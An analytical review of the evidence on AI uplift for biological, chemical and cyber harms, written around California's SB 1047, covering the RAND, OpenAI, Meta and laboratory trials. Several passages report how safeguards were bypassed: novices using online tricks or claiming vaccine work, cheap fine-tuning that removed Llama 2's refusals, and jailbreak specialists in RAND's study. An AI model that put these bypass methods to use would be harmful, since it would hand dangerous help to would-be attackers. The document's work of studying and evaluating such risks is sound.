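# The evidence in 2024 for the weapons and cyberattack harms named in California's SB 1047

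## What harms the bill named and what would count as evidence

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against a short list of disasters. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September, writing that any such law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

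The bill applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a shutdown mechanism, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The state's Attorney General could sue, and the penalty for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat could be up to 10% of the cost of the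 computing used in training.

The bill relied heavily on developers' own tests for critical harm. Its definition of critical harm determined whether anyone could test for it and what a result would mean.

### The two harms in the final text

In the final text, a critical harm is one that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of it, has "caused or materially enabled". The first clause is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it applies if making or using one causes mass casualties. The bill gives no number for mass casualties. Property damage does not count under this clause, so a radiological device that closed a port without killing many people would not have qualified.

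The cyber clause covers attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it counts the harm from a series of attacks together. The bill defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The model must either conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it. This requirement probably excludes a good deal of ordinary help to criminals. For example, a model that polishes the wording of fraudulent emails is useful to an attacker, but it has not given precise instructions for taking down a power grid.

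One further clause covered serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, if they reach the same threshold of casualties or damage. A second covered other harms of comparable severity.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, objected to the $500 million figure. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted the group as calling the threshold "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". The group wanted the figure removed and property damage added to the weapons clause, but legislators did neither. The objection seems right about testing. A developer can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but showing that it could cause $500 million in damage also requires an argument about real defenders, real attackers and how long power outages would last, which tests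 of the model don't provide.

### Harm compared with what?

The bill's text of 16 April 2024 used a different term and test. A model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause one of the listed harms and that harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The cyber clause was also looser, requiring $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure without specifying what the model had to contribute.

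In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the "significantly more difficult" test because its analysts thought the wording excused too much. For example, the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee wrote that narrower exclusion into the bill but admitted that it was imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

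Amendments in August tightened the exclusion again. A harm was now excluded only if the information behind it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave the case the sponsors had in mind: if a model does the expert work of combining obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, the result is still a critical harm, even though the papers are public.

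The final text also left out harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains this as a question judges already know from ordinary injury cases, which is whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. It says the whole definition is meant to ensure that it "only includes marginal risks".

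Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), published the same month Wiener introduced the bill. They compared open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, adopted the same standard in its July 2024 report on open models.

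Both versions of SB 1047 are based on marginal risk, but they assess it differently. The April test was how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model, so everything that makes a weapon hard to build was relevant, including skill, equipment and patience. The final text splits this into whether an ordinary person could have found the information and whether the model made a material difference. Its baseline is odd because the "other sources" in the exclusion include every AI model below the threshold, so more information would have fallen outside the definition as small free models improved.

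Under either version, a transcript of a chatbot reciting facts about anthrax proves very little. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have.

### Evidence about models that did not yet exist

A further difficulty, which the bill's supporters acknowledged, was that the bill covered only models that did not yet exist. Their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* describes the bill as applying only to models "larger than any in existence today", and the dangers as "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess" but that models trained in the next couple of years might. The Future of Life Institute's August 2024 summary, *SB 1047*, likewise said that no available model reached the threshold. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the required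 computing. It answered "Possible, but unlikely" to the question of whether GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could cause a critical harm.

Every study that could be cited in the debate, however, tested a model from 2023 or 2024. A finding that GPT-4 gave no uplift therefore neither contradicted the supporters' claims nor directly supported them. Applying such results to the models the bill covered required extrapolation, which Wiener attempted in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed. Wiener argued that average performance rises predictably with the computing used in training and that safety tests of current models showed "warning signs", so it was prudent to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener also conceded that performance on any individual task is less predictable, which matters because helping to make a particular pathogen is an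 individual task.

The threshold was a rough stand-in for danger. An earlier draft had also covered smaller models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported in June that Wiener had removed that provision and added the $100 million cost test to reassure smaller developers. After that, evidence that a cheaper model was dangerous would have concerned a model the bill didn't cover.

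### What each kind of study can show

Forecasts are the only evidence that is directly about covered models. Some extend the trend in successive models' test scores, and others survey experts about what they expect. A trend line needs several models that have taken the same test, and its value depends on how closely the test is linked to the harm. A survey adds the judgment of people who know the field, but few of them have a record of forecasting events this rare, so their accuracy is hard to check.

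Records of real misuse describe actual attackers and victims, and sometimes the sums of money involved, but they only cover past models. For the worst harms, an empty record is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster were 5% a year (an invented figure), 19 years in 20 would still pass without one. The records are more useful for lesser crimes, where there are enough cases to count, though a company sees only its own users and identifies only the misuse it catches. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model does not, by default, see how people use it.

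In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. A virologist can tell whether an answer that impresses a layperson would fail in the lab, or whether a short hint would get someone past a step where real projects stall. But there is usually no comparison group, so the conclusion rests on the specialist's judgment of what a determined person could have found without the model. Developers also tend, understandably, to withhold the details, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

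Researchers can also test a model alone, with exam questions or hacking exercises. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but they measure the cyberattack harm more directly than the biological weapons harm. The cyber clause covers a model that conducts an attack by itself, so an exercise in which a model breaks into a practice network measures part of what the clause describes. Making a biological weapon requires a person to do physical work. A high score on virology questions doesn't show whether a person with a search engine would have done as well, or whether someone with that knowledge could do the physical work. The version of the model tested also matters, because SB 1047 required developers to consider what a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. Testing a public chatbot that refuses most dangerous requests shows how well its refusals work, but much less about what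 the model could do without them.

Only a controlled experiment measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone internet access, and compare the results. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI both ran experiments of this kind on planning a biological attack. Researchers can't ethically test the real outcome, so they have to use a proxy task, such as writing a plan or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure. The number of participants also limits what an experiment can show.

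Suppose 40 volunteers each try to write a workable plan for a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Researchers randomly assign 20 of them to use the internet alone and 20 to use the internet and an AI model. Graders who do not know which group wrote each plan then pass 4 plans from the first group and 8 from the second. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, a doubling of the success rate.

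The difference could still be due to luck. If the model were useless and the same 12 people would have passed in either group, random assignment would still split them at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 30% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%, so an accurate summary would be that the study found no significant uplift.

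A small study that finds nothing significant is compatible with no uplift and also with a large one, which makes that summary easy to misread as "the model does not help". Suppose the model doubles the success rate, from 20% to 40%. An experiment with 40 people would reach significance only about one time in five. This figure is the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To raise it to the customary 80%, the researchers would need around 90 people in each group. It is more useful to ask which effect sizes a small study can rule out.

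Very large studies have the reverse problem. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise from 20% to 22% would easily pass the test but might not matter for safety. The word "significantly" in the April text meant that the harm would be much harder to cause without the model, not that a difference was statistically significant. Legislators and courts would have to decide how much harder, because no statistical threshold could settle that.

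## Experiments on planning a biological attack with and without AI

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, RAND and OpenAI had each just published a controlled experiment on planning a biological attack. Both reported no statistically significant benefit from using AI. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest benefit, and OpenAI's result depended on a disputed choice of statistical test.

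### RAND's planning teams

RAND's preliminary findings sounded more worrying than its final report. It released the preliminary findings in October 2023 and wrote in its newsletter that models "can produce concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack". Three months later, RAND wrote in the abstract of the final report that existing models "did not measurably change the risk". The two statements are compatible because the first describes text that models produced, without a comparison, while the second compares people who had a model with people who didn't.

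RAND's final report is Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RR-A2977-2, January 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, which involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had "LLM A" and one also had "LLM B". RAND did not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to plan its attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

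Four experts in biology and four in security then judged the plans. They scored biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored again. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score, which penalises a plan that is strong on one measure and weak on the other. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give 2.2.

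| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. If the models made no difference, there would be a 64% chance of a gap at least this large (p = 0.64). The judges did not consider any of the plans workable.

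Each cell of the table represents a single team, so the scores reflect the people as well as the model. For example, the internet-only team in scenario 4, the weakest of its group, spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. Mouton and colleagues thought a team's members probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

RAND did not give a margin of error for the 0.22-point difference, but its published figures are enough to calculate one. Dividing the difference (-0.22) by its t-value (-0.49) gives a standard error of about 0.45. With twelve teams in two groups, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either way, from roughly -1.2 to +0.8 points. The experiment therefore rules out a gain from the models as large as a full point, but not a gain of half a point. Mouton and colleagues similarly warned that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point,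 but would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect one of 0.22.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models of the time, though the scores can't establish this. It based the conclusion partly on the chat logs. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its teams lost time getting it to answer and checking what it said. This is good evidence about two chatbots with their safeguards on, but RAND acknowledged that it did not test models without safeguards.

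Three extra teams worked on scenario 3. Members of two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Although both teams could use a language model, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. The third team, made up of specialists in getting models to ignore their safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24.

That score is not comparable with the others. The team started and finished late, so only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. With half a point taken off, the plan would still rank first in its scenario, but below the best plan in scenario 2. Based on the chat logs, the model seems to have contributed little. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of the plan mainly to diligent reading of published research.

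### OpenAI's biologists and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes a larger experiment with narrower tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet alone.

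Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five written tasks covering the stages of an attack from ideation to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that had also supplied 18 of RAND's 45 team members, wrote the tasks. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could learn the whole process for any one agent. Experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

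With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how people took notes, because a model writes things out at greater length than a person searching the web does. GPT-4 did not save time, and scores for innovation were low in every group. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

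None of these gains counted as statistically significant, because OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless model will appear to make a difference in about one test in 20. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people allow 50 comparisons, so two or three false positives would be unsurprising. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold would be 0.1% instead of 5%.

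OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI didn't specify which of the two groups it meant, but the experts' gain was much larger.

OpenAI also gave the experts a different model, a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so that they wouldn't need to know how to get past refusals. The students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

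OpenAI suggested that this, along with its larger sample and different tasks and scoring, might help to explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. The explanation is plausible given how often LLM A refused requests from RAND's teams. But because the experts differed from the students in both training and model, it is unclear which difference produced the experts' larger gain. The experts' result is also more relevant to SB 1047, which would have required developers to consider what a model could do with its safeguards removed.

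### The dispute over the results

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He said the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one, that a model makes people more accurate. He is probably right. OpenAI itself wrote that in a warning system a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm, and the correction's stricter threshold makes misses more likely.

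Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the random draw happened to put stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

Marcus also noted that on the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level OpenAI considered concerning, against 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time. He asked for a repeat with more experts and a single test fixed in advance, which would have settled the question better than any reanalysis.

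Even a statistically significant result would not have shown whether a difference of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Researchers were still proposing standards in July 2026, when *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposed that trials use scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. SB 1047 did not specify a number of casualties.

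In March, Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI whether they could find information, but both described their results as findings about the threat itself. Walsh also objected to OpenAI's scoring. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so a nearly correct answer could score about the same as a worthless one.

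His last concern was who should run such experiments. A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, but outside researchers may not get access to models like the version of GPT-4 that doesn't refuse requests.

Both organisations had acknowledged that planning is only part of an attack. Mouton and colleagues expected laboratory work to be harder than planning. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to limit attackers than a lack of information. If so, a model that only finds information adds little, and it matters more whether a model can help someone do the physical work.

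### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta ran a third planning trial before it released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper for that release, covers both chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan covering every stage from acquisition to delivery. The teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount.

In Meta's study, the teams with a model used a version of Llama 3 that could search the web, run code and draw on a preloaded collection of hundreds of scientific papers, whereas OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's tools. Experts scored the plans on accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either size of model, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It judged that releasing the models carried a low risk.

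This result is hard to weigh because Meta published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't calculate a margin of error as they can for RAND's experiment. Meta reported a power analysis showing that the sample was large enough, but didn't say what size of effect it could detect. Meta also did not describe testing a version of Llama 3 with the refusals removed, although anyone could download the model's weights and retrain it to stop refusing.

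### Experiments in the laboratory

The strongest later challenge to these findings came from within RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon. They tested three models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper. RAND published the work as expert commentary, so it does not formally reverse the 2024 report.

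Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the assumption, common in reassuring assessments, that a chatbot can't supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people are supposed to acquire only by working beside someone who has it. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argued that much of what such projects need can be put into words. They also showed that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure.

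This weakens the claim that models lack the relevant knowledge. It does not measure uplift, because the researchers had no internet-only group for comparison and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested on a small scale whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With so few people, that difference could easily be luck, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly referred to a red button that the equipment didn't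 have.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They did harmless tasks that stood in for stages of producing a virus, without instructions from staff. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

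Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). People with models did somewhat better on the first core task (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

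So this trial, too, is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' reports suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and people who used them more did no better on the first task. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models lost confidence in them, while those without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

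The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case, since both models and people's skill in using them were improving. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large uplift on computer-based tasks from models of the same generation. The trial gave 57 novices difficult written and programming problems in biology. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, the novices with models beat the experts, who had only the internet and 15 to 30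 minutes a question. Nearly 90% of the novices with models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so much of the measured uplift may have come from people passing on a model's answer. That is enough on a written test, but in Hong and colleagues' laboratory study people had to turn a correct answer into a correct procedure, and most failed with or without a model. By mid-2025, the "mild" effect that OpenAI had found on written tests had become large, at least on problems of this kind, while the effect on physical work remained small or uncertain.

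## Expert tests, company warnings and how the two sides argued about weapons

The RAND and OpenAI experiments were about half a year old when SB 1047 came up for its final votes in August 2024. They were among the few controlled tests of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack, but the politicians, companies and researchers who wrote public letters about the bill rarely mentioned them. The letter writers relied instead on news coverage, company documents, a survey of earlier research and their own expertise.

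### The opponents' evidence

In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, but ample evidence of harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). For the first claim, she cited only the paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open models and marginal risk.

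Kapoor and colleagues picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked whether it covered six things, including existing risks and evidence of marginal risk. For bioweapons, they chose *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), which tested an open model. The study described the threat clearly and covered part of the existing defences, but it did not compare the model with information already on the internet or examine how a terrorist might manage without AI.

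Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was "insufficient" to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Lofgren's sentence is therefore accurate, but the paper found that nobody had measured the risk properly, not that the risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one kind of cyber misuse but made no such judgement about bioweapons. Their policy advice was closer to Lofgren's position, because they wanted governments to fund independent research first and consider further measures if it showed a significant marginal risk.

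A footnote in this paper names the RAND and OpenAI experiments and says that access to language models "does not significantly increase" access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. That is a fair summary of the experiments only if "significantly" is meant in the statistical sense. The footnote adds that information might not be a major barrier for attackers.

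Participants in the political debate seem to have very rarely cited the two experiments directly. Lofgren named neither in her letter to Wiener, and neither did Wiener, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the coalition of business and policy groups that asked for a veto, or the bill's academic supporters in their letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did cite Lofgren's letter when it asked Newsom for a veto.

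Supporters could have answered that the experiments used old models and small samples and covered only planning. Walsh had made much of this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, and RAND and OpenAI had admitted most of it. After the veto, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, described a new set of laboratory tests as one of only "a handful of efforts" and called for many more. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a literature review published in December 2024, found that existing studies were immature and often speculative, and found no sign of an immediate risk from current models.

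NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups went further than Lofgren, calling the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" in a letter to Newsom on 27 August. They pointed out, correctly, that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also cited a news item reporting that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, and so "pose no existential threat to humanity".

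The research behind that item, from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, tested whether models develop abilities that nobody trained into them. It has little bearing on weapons, because SB 1047's weapons clause covered people using a model, and a model that only explains and combines published research could still help them. Iryna Gurevych, one of the senior researchers, said the results didn't mean AI was no threat at all.

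Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) used a related argument in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August. They cited a paper in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent sudden jumps in models' abilities come from the way researchers score the tests. But if abilities improve smoothly, they are easier to predict, which helps Wiener's case for extrapolating from current models.

The opponents' better argument was that the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make CBRN weapons. Researchers whose work alarmed the bill's supporters agreed that such controls were needed, and called for companies to screen every order for synthetic DNA. But it isn't obvious why these controls should replace testing models, since a state can require testing while the federal government controls the tools.

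Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil", partly because federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. In its letter, the firm did not discuss whether a model makes those crimes easier to commit, which the bill would have required developers to test.

### The supporters' evidence

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in a letter on SafeSecureAI (2024), a website supporting the bill. He wrote that national security experts had shown that models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability" in building biological weapons, citing Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Wiener quoted an unnamed expert who had tested one of the models intensively and thought such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

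The expert was probably Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector whose work opens the article. He was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the tasks for OpenAI's experiment and supplied many of RAND's participants, and he co-authored OpenAI's study. In a written statement to a Senate forum, Casagrande (2023) said the firm had been working with developers on red-teaming and controlled experiments since February of that year.

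If Casagrande was the expert, the supporters' most vivid testimony came from someone who had helped produce one of the most reassuring experiments. The two findings are compatible, because the expert compared models a year apart, while OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't.

In spring 2023, Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen that a chatbot had suggested. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had bought the synthetic DNA. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, quotes the Bloomberg article as saying that the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude, which also gave tips on buying the materials. A later *New York Times* article, excerpted on the MIT Media Lab's page *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, says that Esvelt used ChatGPT.

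The blogger Chemjobber argued that synthetic DNA is a long way from a weapon and that a university library would probably help an attacker more. He or she is right that the box proved little about AI, because turning its contents into something infectious would have taken skilled laboratory work, and nobody had checked whether a person with a search engine could have assembled the same box. The demonstration is better evidence that the DNA was too easy to buy.

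Wiener also quoted Esvelt, who expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Esvelt was the senior researcher on the two MIT tests cited most often in this debate. He and Casagrande are well qualified, but much of the supporters' public evidence on biology came from them and their colleagues, so it is less independent than the number of citations suggests.

Wiener's other sources were more cautious than his summary of them:

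- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety report it published with the model in March 2023, said that the model could find and explain obscure public information, but that access to it was not enough to make a weapon.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that models could fill in some missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two or three years.
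- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, listed CBRN information as a risk in its July 2024 guidance on generative AI. The same passage said that recent research had found models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, which sounds like a description of the RAND and OpenAI results.

So one of the documents Wiener cited as evidence of the danger also summarised the best evidence against it.

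Other supporters relied on authority. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary, but cited no study. Three of the four are leading AI researchers and the fourth is a law professor, so they had more expertise in how fast models were improving than in what it takes to build a weapon. They also made a checkable prediction that rejecting the bill would look like an even clearer mistake within a year.

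Anthropic, which gave the final bill measured support, told Newsom that its work with biodefence and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years" (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Outsiders couldn't check most of that work.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, made the boldest claim. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told House Democrats that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". The two MIT tests fit that description if practical assistance means useful answers to people pretending to be attackers, but nobody acquired a weapon in either test.

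### Tests without a comparison group

The first MIT test was a class exercise, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols and explained how people obtain materials and outside help. They occasionally refused, but the groups got around this by using tricks they had found online or saying they were working on a vaccine.

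The exercise shows that safeguards in early 2023 were weak and that a novice could quickly get an outline of the problem. It doesn't show how far the same people would have got without a chatbot, and nobody tried to follow the instructions. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic if someone tried to start one, and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice through starting one.

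In the second test, Gopal and colleagues had 17 people pose as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to the standard version of Meta's Llama 2 and to a version further trained not to refuse. The standard version almost always refused, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one came close.

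Gopal and colleagues then themselves asked the retrained model for the missing pieces, and it supplied them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. Participants lost a lot of time to invented citations and facts.

This test compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. It shows convincingly that safeguards on an open model don't last. Removing them cost about $200, for a model that had cost roughly $5 million to train. The test did not measure uplift, because every participant had both models and could search the web.

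In a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, a business coalition objected that the bill could make developers liable if somebody else trained their model on CBRN data the developers had never used. Gopal and colleagues tried something similar, spending about $20 to train the retrained model further on virology papers, and it did not noticeably improve. This was one cheap attempt with a weak model, so it doesn't settle what a well-funded group could do.

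In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute reported a larger test, in which several leading models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute kept the questions private and did not name the models. The result showed that the models had expert knowledge of the kind written questions can test, but not that this knowledge would help an attacker.

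Nearly all of this evidence was about biology, although the letters often treated CBRN as a single risk. The evidence on chemical weapons consisted of the institute's chemistry questions and Meta's trial of Llama 3, which found no significant uplift. The public had little evidence on nuclear and radiological weapons beyond OpenAI's brief account of specialists red-teaming GPT-4, so neither side had much basis for claims about them. That evidence was scarce partly because a realistic test of whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon would involve classified information.

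### OpenAI's "medium" rating and the veto

On 12 September 2024, while Newsom was considering the bill, OpenAI released early versions of its o1 model and rated their CBRN risk "medium". It had rated GPT-4o "low" the month before. OpenAI explained that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack the laboratory skills.

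Bengio told the *Financial Times* that if OpenAI had reached medium risk, this made legislation like SB 1047 more urgent. The rating was a sign that the risk was increasing, and it came from a company that opposed the bill. But OpenAI had defined the scale itself, and its rules allowed it to release a model rated "medium". The rating also concerned people who were already experts, whereas the bill's supporters mostly worried about AI giving dangerous abilities to non-experts.

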